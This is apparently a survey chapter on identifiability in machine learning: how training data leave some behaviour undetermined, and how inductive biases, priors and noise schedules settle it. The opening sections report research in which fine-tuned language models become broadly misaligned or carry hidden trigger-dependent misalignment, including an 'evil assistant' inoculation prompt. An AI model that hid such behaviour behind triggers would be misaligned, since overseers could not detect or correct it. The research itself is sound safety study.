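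Fine-tuning changed how the model answered ordinary questions, even though answering them as before would also have fitted the new data perfectly. The thermometer model can change in the same way. If it starts at the correct weights, (3, 0), and trains on equal readings with a new target of 5·x1, gradient descent takes it to (4, 1). Its prediction for the input (0, 1) goes from 0 to 1, although no example had an input like that.

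Several controls help explain which reading the model adopts. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a security lesson. Betley and colleagues conclude that the intent implied by the data matters as well as the code itself. They also found the effect in a model that had never had safety training, so that training cannot be the only cause.

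One explanation is that earlier training on human text gave the model a compact representation of malicious characters, and that strengthening it is an easy way to fit the new data. Consistent with this, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern in the model's activations. Fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens this feature, which then appears on unrelated prompts.

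Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for runs that ended on a narrower reading. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, varied the learning-rate schedule, and searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behaviour elsewhere. The apparent differences shrank as they asked more test questions, so they found no clear alternative. The outcome therefore looks consistent, though they varied only the schedule. The model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning also predicted 20–50% of the variation in its scores between questions afterwards. Earlier training therefore explains part of the result, and the fine-tuning data matter too.

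The effect is less uniform than the headline rates suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it depends heavily on minor properties of the data. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure the misalignment almost at once, but most of this apparent improvement disappeared when the responses were of comparable length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that using a different judge or threshold on the same answers changes the rates substantially, and calls the reason for such broad generalisation "contested".

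### Changing the reading with a prompt

If the data fit two readings, a developer can try to change which one the model learns without changing the training responses. In *inoculation prompting*, the developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to every training prompt, then leaves it out when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues first tried this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), training GPT-4.1 on maths solutions written in Spanish and all in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to use both Spanish and capitals. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. In a second test, half the training responses were in Spanish and half in French, and the fine-tuned model used Spanish about 60% of the time. When the same instruction was added only to the prompts for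 the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

For emergent misalignment, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" sharply reduced broad misalignment in three settings, and the models still learned the narrow task. The wording has to describe the trait, since a similar prompt that mentioned writing code but not the flaws in it did not help.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. A third input in the thermometer model would work the same way. If this input equals x1 throughout training and its coefficient starts at 3, with a and b at 0, the model fits from the first step and a and b never move. If the third input is then removed, the prediction is 0. A concurrent paper by Wichers and colleagues, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), supports this account. It found that how strongly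 a prompt brought out a trait before training predicted the prompt's effect on what the model learned.

The unwanted trait does not disappear, however. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against five harmful datasets. The model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average with no system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation), and 48.1% of the time with the training instruction restored. Some of the increase may be obedience, since a model told to be evil might comply without special training. But Tan and colleagues had found that even the prompt "You write secure code" could bring back misalignment in a model inoculated on insecure code, which obedience does not explain.

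Kwon and colleagues then asked which prompts bring the behaviour back. For each prompt, they compared the model's activations just before it answered with its average activations on the inoculated training examples. The similarity between the two had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misalignment, against 0.67 for the similarity of the prompts as text. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.77 and 0.51. These correlations do not prove that the similarity in activations causes the behaviour.

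This is close to a dormant outcome, but "dormant" only describes behavior on the prompts that somebody has tried. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. When they asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembles the coding data, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. In another experiment, a fifth of the data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to "I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers to "I feel bored on a fishing trip" were misaligned.

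*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a related effect after reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own answers. Misalignment came to depend partly on the format of the training prompts, and adding similar instructions to the test questions weakened the protection.

### Finding the questions and predicting the answers

One reading is that symmetry matters most, because it identifies what training leaves open. Another is that the learner's *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some hypotheses over others that fit equally well, matters more because it determines what the model learns in those cases.

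The mixed-data experiment is good evidence for symmetry analysis. The data contained ordinary questions with good answers and coding requests with bad ones, but no ordinary questions in a coding format. That gap is visible without training a model, and the misalignment appeared there even though the standard tests showed none. The analysis also identifies which data would help. In the group experiment, a single entry on which the tables disagree would be enough to rule out one of the two groups.

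Symmetry can sometimes predict the answer as well. Image classifiers often end training with almost identical activations for all pictures of one class, so their last layers no longer separate one cat from another. In *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a standard network that does this and a version without parameter symmetries such as the freedom to swap two units. The differences within a class survived in the altered network, so parameter symmetry helps determine which distinctions the standard network discards. Ziyin and colleagues concede that in most of their examples the effect also requires something else, such as weight decay or training noise.

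Defenders of the inductive-bias view can reply that a list of ties is too long to be a forecast. The insecure-code data also fit "harm people, but only on Tuesdays", and the loss gives no reason to worry about one broad reading more than another. They can also point to cases where what the model learned changed while the objective stayed the same. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish, then fine-tuned it on capitalised Spanish responses under the prompt "You are Bob". The prompt protected against learning Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did, but had no such effect without the earlier training. (A matching test, in which "Alice" used capitals, worked less well.) Similarly, searches for truth in a model's activations tend to find whichever feature is most prominent.

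The evidence favours the inductive-bias view of what models end up doing. Its weakness is that people have mostly identified the tie-breaker after seeing the result. Betley and colleagues note that emergent misalignment surprised even researchers in the field. The best advance predictor here, a model's activations before fine-tuning, explains at most half of the variation between questions.

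## Hidden causes that data cannot separate

Latent-variable models are a good test case for predictions from symmetry, because researchers can often work out exactly what the data cannot determine, and those who simulate their data know the right answer. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that, by assumption, helped generate the data. The model consists of a *prior*, which is a probability distribution for the latent variables, and a *generator*, which is a function that turns them into observations. The objective rewards a model only for how probable it makes the observations.

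### The rotation in factor analysis

The classical example is factor analysis:

x = Wz + noise.

Here z is a list of latent variables with a standard Gaussian prior, which means that they are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Training has to find the matrix W. Suppose that x1 and x2 are pupils' scores in arithmetic and reading, measured from the average. One candidate is W = diag(2, 1), in which one latent variable affects only arithmetic and the other only reading. Turning the latent axes by 45 degrees with a rotation matrix R gives another candidate, WR:

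| | Effect of z1 on (arithmetic, reading) | Effect of z2 on (arithmetic, reading) |
|---|---|---|
| W | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| WR | (1.41, 0.71) | (−1.41, 0.71) |

In WR, z1 looks like a general ability that raises both scores, and z2 looks like a leaning towards reading and away from arithmetic.

The noise is the same in both models. Without it, the covariance matrix of the scores is W times its own transpose, and since RRᵀ is the identity matrix,

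(WR)(WR)ᵀ = W·RRᵀ·Wᵀ = WWᵀ = diag(4, 1).

A Gaussian distribution depends only on its mean and covariance, so every possible data set has the same probability under both models. The same is true for a rotation by any other angle. Testing more pupils therefore cannot show whether there is a general ability.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) also explains the problem by counting matrix entries. With ten observed variables and ten latent ones, W has 100 entries, but the covariance matrix has only 55 distinct entries. The difference of 45 is the number of parameters needed to specify a rotation of ten axes.

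This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of the distribution of scores, but it matters to anyone who wants to change a cause. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2023), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, imagine two labs that have fitted equivalent models and set the latent variables to the same values to generate an observation. With the models in our example, if both labs set z to (1, 0), one gets the scores (2, 0) and the other gets (1.41, 0.71).

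### Allowed priors and allowed generators

Xi and Bloem-Reddy also prove a general result. Let A be a reversible transformation of the latent space. Replacing z with A(z), and the generator with one that undoes A before doing anything else, leaves the data unchanged. But the new model is a rival only if the designer's assumptions permit it, so A has to turn an allowed prior into an allowed prior and an allowed generator into an allowed generator. The theorem states that the ambiguity consists of exactly the transformations that do both:

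ambiguity = A(priors) ∩ A(generators).

The proof assumes that every generator is one-to-one, that all of them can produce the same set of observations, and that the noise does not hide differences between them.

In factor analysis with an invertible W, the generators are linear, so the transformation A must be linear too. A must also preserve the standard Gaussian, which is the only allowed prior. Only rotations and reflections meet both conditions. Doubling z1 is linear but changes the prior, and no linear generator can undo the many nonlinear transformations that preserve it. A designer can therefore reduce the ambiguity by restricting either the priors or the generators.

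### Removing the rotation with non-Gaussian sources

Independent component analysis (ICA) keeps the linear generator but assumes that the latent variables, or *sources*, are independent and not Gaussian. Suppose that z1 and z2 are fair coin flips worth +1 or −1. Without noise, W = diag(2, 1) produces the four observations (±2, ±1), which are the corners of a rectangle. The rotated matrix WR produces (±2.83, 0) and (0, ±1.41), which are the corners of a diamond. Both sets have covariance diag(4, 1), but a few observations are enough to tell them apart.

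Under suitable conditions, ICA determines the sources up to shifts, reordering, rescaling and sign flips, as Forré (2026) sets out in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*. No better proof could remove the Gaussian exception. Rescaling is possible in ICA but not in factor analysis because ICA does not fix the prior in advance, as Xi and Bloem-Reddy point out.

The central limit theorem suggests how to find the sources. A mixture of independent variables is usually closer to a Gaussian, or bell curve, than the variables themselves are. For example, a coin flip has two equally likely values, but the sum of two flips has three, and the middle one is the most common. ICA therefore looks for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian.

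Whether data can show the direction of cause and effect can depend on the same assumption. Suppose two standardised variables are correlated and one causes the other through a linear effect plus independent noise. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, "x1 causes x2" and "x2 causes x1" fit equally well if everything is Gaussian, but the data can show the direction if the variables are not Gaussian.

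### Why nonlinear mixing brings the ambiguity back

Non-Gaussian sources are not enough if the generator can be nonlinear, as Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999. Manring and Huang (2026), in *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, describe a construction that makes this concrete. Take two independent sources, each spread evenly between 0 and 1:

1. Stretch each source so that it becomes standard Gaussian. The pair (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0).
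2. Rotate by 45 degrees, which gives (0.91, 0.91).
3. Squeeze each value back to the range from 0 to 1, which gives (0.82, 0.82).

The new sources are still independent and evenly spread, but each depends on both old ones. A flexible nonlinear generator can undo these steps and so produce exactly the same data from the new sources, but a linear one cannot undo them.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) turned this into an impossibility theorem. A representation is *disentangled* if changing one true factor, such as the size of an object, changes only one of its coordinates. For any prior with a density and two or more independent latent variables, infinitely many transformations preserve the prior while making every new variable depend on every old one almost everywhere. A representation that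 is disentangled for one generative model is therefore entangled for another that fits the data equally well.

Locatello and colleagues then used six methods to train more than 12,000 *variational autoencoders* (VAEs) on seven image data sets with known factors. A VAE's encoder network turns each input into a probability distribution over latent variables, and its decoder network reconstructs the input from a sample. Each method added a term to the loss that was meant to encourage disentanglement. On average, the choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. The objective and the strength of its extra term together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed.

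They also found no reliable way to recognise a good run without labels for the true factors. In one test, they chose the settings that scored best on one data set and measure, then tried them on a different data set and measure. The resulting model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one in only 54.9% of trials.

The theorem proves that the distinction is undetermined when nothing is known about the data. Locatello and colleagues say that real data may have structure that a suitable learner could exploit. In the experiments, what these methods learned depended heavily on chance.

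### Side information and known invariances

Observing an additional variable, such as a class label or the time of a measurement, can help separate hidden causes when more observations of the same kind would not. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) lets the prior over the latent variables depend on such a variable. Suppose the additional variable is the environment, and two independent Gaussian latent variables both have variance 1 in one environment but variances 4 and 1 in another. A 45-degree rotation preserves the prior in the first environment. In the second, it gives the latent variables a covariance of 1.5, so they are no longer independent and the rotation is ruled out.

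Khemakhem and colleagues prove that, with enough sufficiently different environments and a suitable family of priors, the only remaining ambiguity is often the order of the latent variables and a separate transformation of each one. In Xi and Bloem-Reddy's terms, a transformation must be compatible with the allowed priors in every environment, so adding an environment cannot increase the ambiguity. They also prove that fixing the priors in advance in enough environments can remove the ambiguity completely.

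Khemakhem and colleagues' approach uses differences between parts of the data, but one can also use what stays the same. In *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) show that one principle covers 30 earlier results in *causal representation learning*, which tries to recover hidden causes and the relations between them. Suppose that each pair of photographs shows the same object in different light. One trains an encoder so that part of its output is equal for both photographs and still contains everything they have in common. That part then captures the object but not the light, although it may mix the object's size with its shape.

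Yao and colleagues call such knowledge a data symmetry. It only has to specify what some of the observations share, and need not map the training set onto itself. In general, their method does not identify latent variables outside the shared parts, such as the lighting here. The shared property need not have a causal meaning. In a simulation, they replaced an intervention with an artificial change with no causal meaning, to show that methods designed for interventions rely only on what the change leaves unchanged.

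Another test of the principle used videos of ants to estimate how exposure to a chemical affects grooming. A penalty that made the classifier's error similar across experiments reduced the average bias in the estimated effect from 100% of the true effect to 20%. Making the penalty too strong worsened the results.

This is good evidence that the penalty helps prediction, but not that the classifier found the true causes. In *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023) prove that predicting a target well in every environment does not identify its causes. Such a predictor first encodes the input and then computes a prediction from the code. If the code is scrambled in any reversible way and unscrambled before the last step, the predictions stay the same in every environment. Requiring the last step to be linear doesn't solve the problem. If the target depends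 on only one latent variable, the others remain unconstrained. Bing and colleagues note that this does not matter to someone who only wants robust predictions.

### Finding the same answer and finding the true one

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, separate two properties that researchers often treat as one. Let f and f′ be the representations from any two runs that reach the lowest possible loss, and let u be the true latent variables. Both definitions allow a simple transformation h, such as a rotation, and an error of at most ε:

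- *Statistical identifiability*: for some h, ‖f − h∘f′‖ ≤ ε. All runs find nearly the same representation.
- *Structural identifiability*: for some h, ‖h∘f − u‖ ≤ ε. All runs find nearly the true one.

If every run finds the truth, then all runs agree, but runs can also agree on something false.

Nelson and colleagues prove that runs will nearly agree if the data determine the network's final outputs and the layers between the representation and those outputs nearly preserve distances. If the layers preserved distances exactly, two representations with the same outputs could differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift. If distances can stretch or shrink by a factor of up to 1 + L, the error is at most proportional to √(2L + L²). This bound loosens quickly, since the square root is already 0.14 for a distortion of 1%. Nelson and colleagues say that the condition on distances is hard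 to check in real networks, though common training techniques may push networks towards it.

The remaining rotation is the one from factor analysis, and ICA can remove it if the representation has independent, non-Gaussian components. Nelson and colleagues tested this on pairs of networks trained separately on the same data. For masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, the average mismatch was 0.197 of the width of the latent space after the best reordering of coordinates. The best rotation, which one can find only by comparing the two networks directly, reduced it to 0.109. Applying ICA to each network separately reduced it to 0.145, or 59% of the possible improvement. The figure was 40% for an image classifier and 25% for a small language model. (Theory for language models' last layers allows any invertible linear transformation, not just rotations.)

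They then applied ICA to OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder trained on microscope images of stained cells. These images vary with technical factors, such as which plate the cells were on, as well as biological ones. The classifier's task was to distinguish cells in which researchers had disrupted a gene from untreated cells, on plates it had not trained on. The table gives AUROC averaged over the six genes. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random treated example above a random untreated one. The table also gives how much higher AUROC was with the most useful quarter of the coordinates than with the rest.

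| Representation | Average AUROC | Advantage of the top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.690 | 16% |
| Whitened (uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance) | 0.717 | 33% |
| Whitened, then rotated by ICA | 0.733 | 39% |
| Whitened, then rotated at random | 0.703 | 29% |

Rotation neither adds nor removes information, so ICA's advantage over the random-rotation control must come from the choice of axes. The classifier was built from decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time and so benefit from well-chosen axes. ICA's gain over whitening alone was small, however, and only 0.004 for the gene PLK1. The true latent variables of these cells are unknown, so the experiment can show that the new coordinates are more useful but not that they are the real causes.

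### Why networks often find sensible factors anyway

Trained networks often find sensible factors, which is an obvious objection to the impossibility theorem. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) accepts that some models may naturally settle on the disentangled solution, because the theorem ignores the structure of real data. If they do, something must break the tie in favor of that solution, and in several cases it can be identified.

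For VAEs, it is a shortcut in the encoder. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) shows that rotating the latent space leaves the ideal loss unchanged. In practice, however, designers usually make the encoder treat the latent variables as uncorrelated once the input is known, presumably because this is easier to compute. In the example of the pupils' scores, with noise of variance 1, the latent variables given a pupil's scores have these covariances:

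- under W, diag(0.2, 0.5);
- under WR, 0.35 for each variance and 0.15 between the two variables.

The restricted encoder can represent the first exactly but not the second, which raises the loss for WR by about 0.10 per pupil. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) confirms the effect in linear VAEs. Models with and without the restriction both fitted the data, but only the restricted ones aligned their latent variables with its independent components.

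The shortcut favours perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them, but these may not be the true causes. Pupils with a general ability and pupils without one produce the same distribution of scores, so the VAE will return diag(2, 1) for both, which is statistical identifiability without structural identifiability.

Nelson and colleagues found that ordinary autoencoders followed by ICA also recover known factors. They scored *modularity*, the degree to which each coordinate encodes only one factor, on four image data sets. ICA raised the average from 0.39 to 0.65, higher than the specialised methods they compared it with. The theory assumes that the true factors are independent and non-Gaussian, and that the process that produced the images nearly preserves distances. A white square moving sideways across a black background fits the distance assumption well, because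 each small step changes the same number of pixels. The gain was largest on simple rendered shapes, from 0.34 to 0.79, and almost absent on photographs of a real robot, from 0.42 to 0.44. The researchers also used the true factors to select the best models, but this information is unavailable under the theorem's assumptions.

Manring and Huang rely instead on the shape of the sources. The density of the Laplace distribution has a kink at its peak. They prove that if the generator and its inverse are very smooth (real analytic), no allowed transformation can mix such sources, because it would have to move the kinks. The stretching and squeezing in the three-step construction are not smooth enough at the peak.

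In simulations with five sources, the sources recovered by networks built from tanh, a smooth function, had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true ones. For networks built from leaky ReLU, which has a corner, the average was 0.14. On daily returns for 15 companies' shares, ten networks with a Laplace prior agreed with one another more closely than ten with a Gaussian prior, with average correlations of 0.87 and 0.52. Nobody knows the true sources of share returns, so these correlations are evidence only that the runs agree.

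Another set of simulations used 15 sources and kept the smooth networks, but changed the distribution of the sources:

| Source distribution | Identifiable in theory? | Correlation with true sources |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Yes | 0.97 |
| Gaussian | No | 0.51 |
| Gamma | No | 0.51 |
| Triangular | Yes | 0.45 |
| Laplace with its tails cut off | Yes | 0.48 |

The theorem covers the last two distributions, but training did no better on them than on the Gaussian. Both have a bounded range, where a smooth function can approximate the forbidden mixing arbitrarily closely, so a wrong solution can score almost as well as the right one. Manring and Huang had predicted this failure from the theory.

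## Near-symmetries: losses that barely register how common each kind of data is

Near-ties, like the one between right and wrong solutions in Manring and Huang's simulations, are more common than exact ties, because real data usually break a symmetry at least slightly.

Suppose the second thermometer reads 0.01 degrees too high half the time and 0.01 degrees too low the other half. On the line a + b = 3, the average squared error is now 0.0001·b² instead of zero. The only perfect fit is (3, 0), so both coefficients are now identifiable. But the even split (1.5, 1.5) has a loss of only 0.000225, and gradient descent corrects the split nearly 200,000 times more slowly than it corrects the sum. Training would almost certainly stop before it got the split right.

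A *near-symmetry* is a transformation that changes the loss by too little to steer training reliably. This threshold depends on how long training lasts, how much data there is and how noisy the data is.

Cai and Shi (2026), in *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*, measure the damage a near-symmetry can do with the *ε-identifiability modulus*:

A(ε) = the largest error of any hypothesis whose excess loss is at most ε.

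The excess loss is the loss minus the lowest possible loss, and the user chooses how to measure the error. If A(0) = 0, the objective identifies the truth exactly. For the slightly mismatched thermometers, with the error measured in b, A(ε) = 100·√ε. A is zero at ε = 0, but an excess loss of only 0.0001 allows an error of 1. With perfectly matched thermometers, A is infinite even at ε = 0.

A single bad hypothesis with a low loss shows that the modulus is large, so showing that it is small requires ruling out all such hypotheses.

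### Fitting the slope of the log-density

One well-studied near-symmetry concerns how common each kind of data is. It appears in *score matching*, a way to fit probability distributions. Many models define a density as p(x) = exp(−U(x))/Z, where a network computes U, and Z is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Z is often too expensive to compute. Score matching avoids it by fitting the slope of log p(x), since log Z is a constant and has no slope. The loss is half the average squared difference between the model's slope and the true one. (Statisticians call this slope the "score", which is unrelated to the score an objective gives.)

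Unfortunately, mixture weights cancel in the same way. Inside an isolated cluster of data, changing the cluster's weight multiplies the density by a constant, which leaves the slope of the log density unchanged. Wenliang, Sutherland and colleagues point out in *Learning Deep Kernels for Exponential Family Densities* (2019) that if two clusters are completely disconnected, the loss is the same for every choice of weights, which is an exact symmetry. If the density between the clusters is positive everywhere, the slope in the gap does determine the weights, but there may be few or no samples there.

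For example, take two bell curves of standard deviation 1, centred at −6 and +6. Compare a model that gives them equal weight with one that gives the left-hand curve a weight of 0.9:

- At x = −4, near the left-hand cluster, both slopes are −2. They differ by less than 10⁻¹⁹.
- At x = 0, halfway between the clusters, the slopes are 0 and −4.8. But only about one sample in 50 million falls within half a unit of this point.

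*Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions* (Wenliang and Kanagawa, 2020) proves that the loss from giving clusters the wrong weights goes to zero as the clusters move apart. In one example, the true weight was 0.5, and a model with a weight of 0.1 had a loss of about 4 × 10⁻⁸. A model can also put half its probability on a cluster absent from the data and have a loss of about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

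With unlimited data, score matching would still find the right weights in these examples, but it may need a lot of data to do so. Koehler, Heckett and Risteski (2022), in *Statistical Efficiency of Score Matching*, show that it can be much less efficient than maximum likelihood, the standard method, which chooses the model that makes the data most probable. This happens when the distribution has a large isoperimetric constant, as it does when a narrow bottleneck separates its parts.

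The error may also be harmless. Wenliang and Kanagawa note that a model with the wrong weights may still be suitable for removing noise from a data point, which requires only local slopes. It is less suitable for generating samples from the whole distribution.

### Predicting hidden text

Cai and Shi study a similar near-symmetry in *masked prediction*, in which a model sees part of a text and predicts the hidden part. Developers trained BERT, an influential early language model, this way. A *mask schedule* specifies how often training hides each possible set of tokens.

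Suppose that half of the documents are code and half are prose. A model has learned both kinds perfectly, except that it treats 90% of documents as code. By Bayes' rule, its odds that a given document is code are always nine times too high. If β is the true probability of code given the visible text and β′ is the model's probability, the excess loss on that text is

β·ln(β/β′) + (1 − β)·ln((1 − β)/(1 − β′)).

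The unit is the *nat*, which is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms.

| Visible text | True probability of code | Model's probability of code | Excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 90% | 0.51 |
| Suggests code | 90% | 98.8% | 0.13 |
| Almost certainly code | 99.9% | 99.99% | 0.0013 |
| Almost certainly prose | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.0058 |

A model's wrong estimate of how common each kind of document is hardly affects its predictions once the visible text reveals the kind. The error therefore raises the loss noticeably only where the text leaves the kind uncertain.

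Cai and Shi prove that the full mismatch of 0.51 nats always splits into two parts. One part is the model's error about how probable the visible text is, and the other is its error in predicting the hidden text. Masked prediction only penalises the second. (Next-token prediction also penalises errors on the opening tokens, so it does register how common each kind of document is.)

They also prove bounds on the excess loss, assuming that training always leaves at least m tokens visible and that, apart from rare exceptions, the remaining uncertainty about the kind of document shrinks exponentially with the number of visible tokens. If two kinds are equally common, a model that gives one of them any weight between 0.25 and 0.75 has an excess loss of at most 24·exp(−c·m), where the constant c depends on the data. The modulus therefore stays at 0.25 or more even when ε is as small as this bound.

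Another bound doesn't need this assumption. Up to constant factors, the excess loss equals the size of the weight error (measured as in the table's first row) times the average of β(1 − β), the uncertainty left by the visible text. The mask schedule therefore matters a lot. A schedule that always hides 15% of the tokens never leaves a long document mostly hidden. But if training draws the fraction to hide uniformly between 0 and 1, as some diffusion language models do, it hides all of a 1,023-token text in one of every 1,024 examples on average.

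With more than two kinds of document, the loss depends on how common one kind is only if the visible text sometimes leaves it unclear whether a document is of that kind. Suppose the visible text always separates code from prose but never separates fiction from news. Changing the overall share of code then has no effect on the loss, even though the kind of document often remains uncertain.

### Sometimes hiding everything

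The obvious remedy is to hide the whole text in some training examples. Cai and Shi prove that if a fraction π₀ of examples are fully hidden and the model's excess loss is ε, its probability for any event is off by at most √(ε/(2π₀)). For example, with 1% of examples fully hidden and an excess loss of 0.0001, no probability can be wrong by more than about 0.07. They also show that a masking schedule that never hides the whole text cannot give such a guarantee for all data.

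The proof, however, requires a loss that scores all the hidden tokens jointly, whereas BERT-style training scores each one separately. If every token is hidden, a model could draw each one independently, at the right frequency for its position, and have no excess loss on those examples. The blindness result still extends to BERT-style training if enough text stays visible.

Cai and Shi tested the theory on artificial sequences of 63 symbols, using only two distinct symbols. One kind of sequence had mostly the first symbol, and the other had mostly the second. They fixed everything except the weight, which started at 0.4 and should have reached 0.5. The original schedule left 31 of the 63 symbols visible.

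| Mask schedule | Predicted steps to halve the error | Steps with exact gradients | Median steps with random batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 31 visible | 1.1 billion | more than 100,000 | more than 100,000 |
| 3% fully hidden | 924 | 945 | 1,000 |
| 10% with one symbol visible | 770 | 776 | 900 |

With the original schedule and exact gradients, the weight moved only from 0.4 to 0.400006 after 100,000 steps. A run that started at 0.5 would have stayed there. We can therefore predict from this near-symmetry that the weight will stay wherever the tie-breakers put it, whether or not that value is correct.

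More data would not have been a practical solution either. For sequences of 1,023 symbols with 511 visible, Cai and Shi calculated that it would take about 6 × 10¹¹⁵ examples for the excess loss from a weight of 0.75 to equal one standard error. Hiding all the symbols in one example per thousand reduced that number to about 16,000.

Real text is probably less extreme. Cai and Shi used simple classifiers to estimate how uncertain a document's kind remains as more of its text is revealed. For Python code and English prose, the uncertainty fell about 183-fold between 1 and 1,024 tokens. For German and English, it fell about 91-fold between 1 and 256 tokens. A power law fitted the decline better than an exponential over the range where they compared the curves. They did not train a language model on these texts, so the effect on a real model's weights is unknown. The measured decline might also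 be faster with better classifiers.

### Why diffusion models get the weights right

Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, found that diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images, can recover mixture weights accurately. One might have expected large errors in the weights, because these models learn by a form of score matching.

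They attribute this to the noise used in training. A diffusion model learns the slope of the log-density at many noise levels, from clean data to almost pure noise. It generates a sample by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Adding noise preserves each cluster's weight but makes the clusters overlap.

In the example with centres at −6 and +6, the usual noising process shrinks the data while adding noise, so the centres move together but each cluster keeps its width. When the centres reach −1 and +1, the density at the midpoint has risen from 6 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.24. The slope there is 0 for equal weights and −0.8 for a left-hand weight of 0.9. Many noisy samples now fall where the slopes differ, so a wrong weight noticeably raises the loss at this noise level.

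This is consistent with the rule that adding noise to data cannot add information. The clean samples already contain the information, since anyone could count how many fall in each cluster, but it is hard to recover from the slope at zero noise. Dennehy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, estimates from noisy measurements of the slope at an intermediate noise level have at most half the worst-case squared error of any estimate from such measurements at zero noise.

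They also define a sensitivity index L, which is the smallest value of

(diffusion loss from a wrong weight) / (error in the weight)²

over all wrong weights. The error in the weight is therefore at most √(loss/L), which bounds the modulus for models that differ only in this weight. For two bell-shaped clusters of equal width, Dennehy and colleagues prove a positive lower bound on L that does not depend on the number of dimensions. In an example with centres 9 standard deviations apart, L was at least 0.27, so a loss of 0.0001 would allow a weight error of at most about 0.02.

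Their test on real images used handwritten 1s and 8s, with 1s making up 40% of the data. They compressed the images with an autoencoder, trained diffusion models on the result, and used a classifier to count the digits in the generated samples. With a standard noise schedule, which sets how quickly noise increases, the share of 1s had a relative error of 1%. With a schedule designed to spend little time at the informative noise levels, L fell by a factor of 10 and the relative error rose to 31%. The generated digits looked about equally good in both cases, so inspecting individual images would not have revealed the problem.

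An experiment by Dennehy and colleagues with artificial clusters in ten dimensions helps separate errors in learning from errors in generation. They used the exact slopes, so the model had nothing to learn, and generated samples in 100 coarse steps. Schedules with a lower L made the clusters' weights less accurate, but their positions and shapes remained accurate. This fits a result in *When Scores Learn Geometry*, by Li, Shen and colleagues, that at low noise the slope carries far more information about where the data lie than about how probability is distributed among them.

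Luo and Hashemi (2026), in *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression*, give a more general reason for the success of diffusion. They study a mixture of two regression lines. With a suitable weighting of noise levels, the score-matching losses add up to

(mismatch between model and data at zero noise) − (mismatch at the highest noise level).

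The mismatch here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which maximum likelihood minimises. If the highest noise level hides nearly all differences between model and data, the second term almost vanishes and the total behaves like maximum likelihood. For completely separate clusters with a true weight of 0.5 and a model weight of 0.9, the first term is 0.51 nats, however far apart the clusters are.

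But no single noise level is enough. Luo and Hashemi prove that the training signal for the weight vanishes at any fixed level as the separation grows. They also describe a related result from *Diffusion-based Denoising Beats Vanilla Score Matching in Parameter Estimation* (Lütke Schwienhorst, Klein and Lederer, 2026), which bounds the error in estimating the weights of two known bell curves. With a good choice of the highest noise level, the bound does not depend on the separation.

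### What a forecast has to include

Anyone who forecast that diffusion models would get the weights wrong would have been misled by analysing the loss only at zero noise. The full diffusion loss, taken over all noise levels, does depend on the weights. The equivalent mistake for masked prediction would be to ignore the mask schedule. The forecast about strings of "a"s and "b"s failed for a different reason, which is that the loss left the answer open and a tie-breaker settled it.

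With the noise levels included, the analysis predicted which schedules would give worse weights. This is good evidence that near-symmetries can predict failures, but the index would be hard to use as an early warning because computing L requires the true weight and the true slopes. For the handwritten digits, Dennehy and colleagues had to use trained models in place of the true slopes. Their proof that L is positive also covers only bell-shaped clusters.

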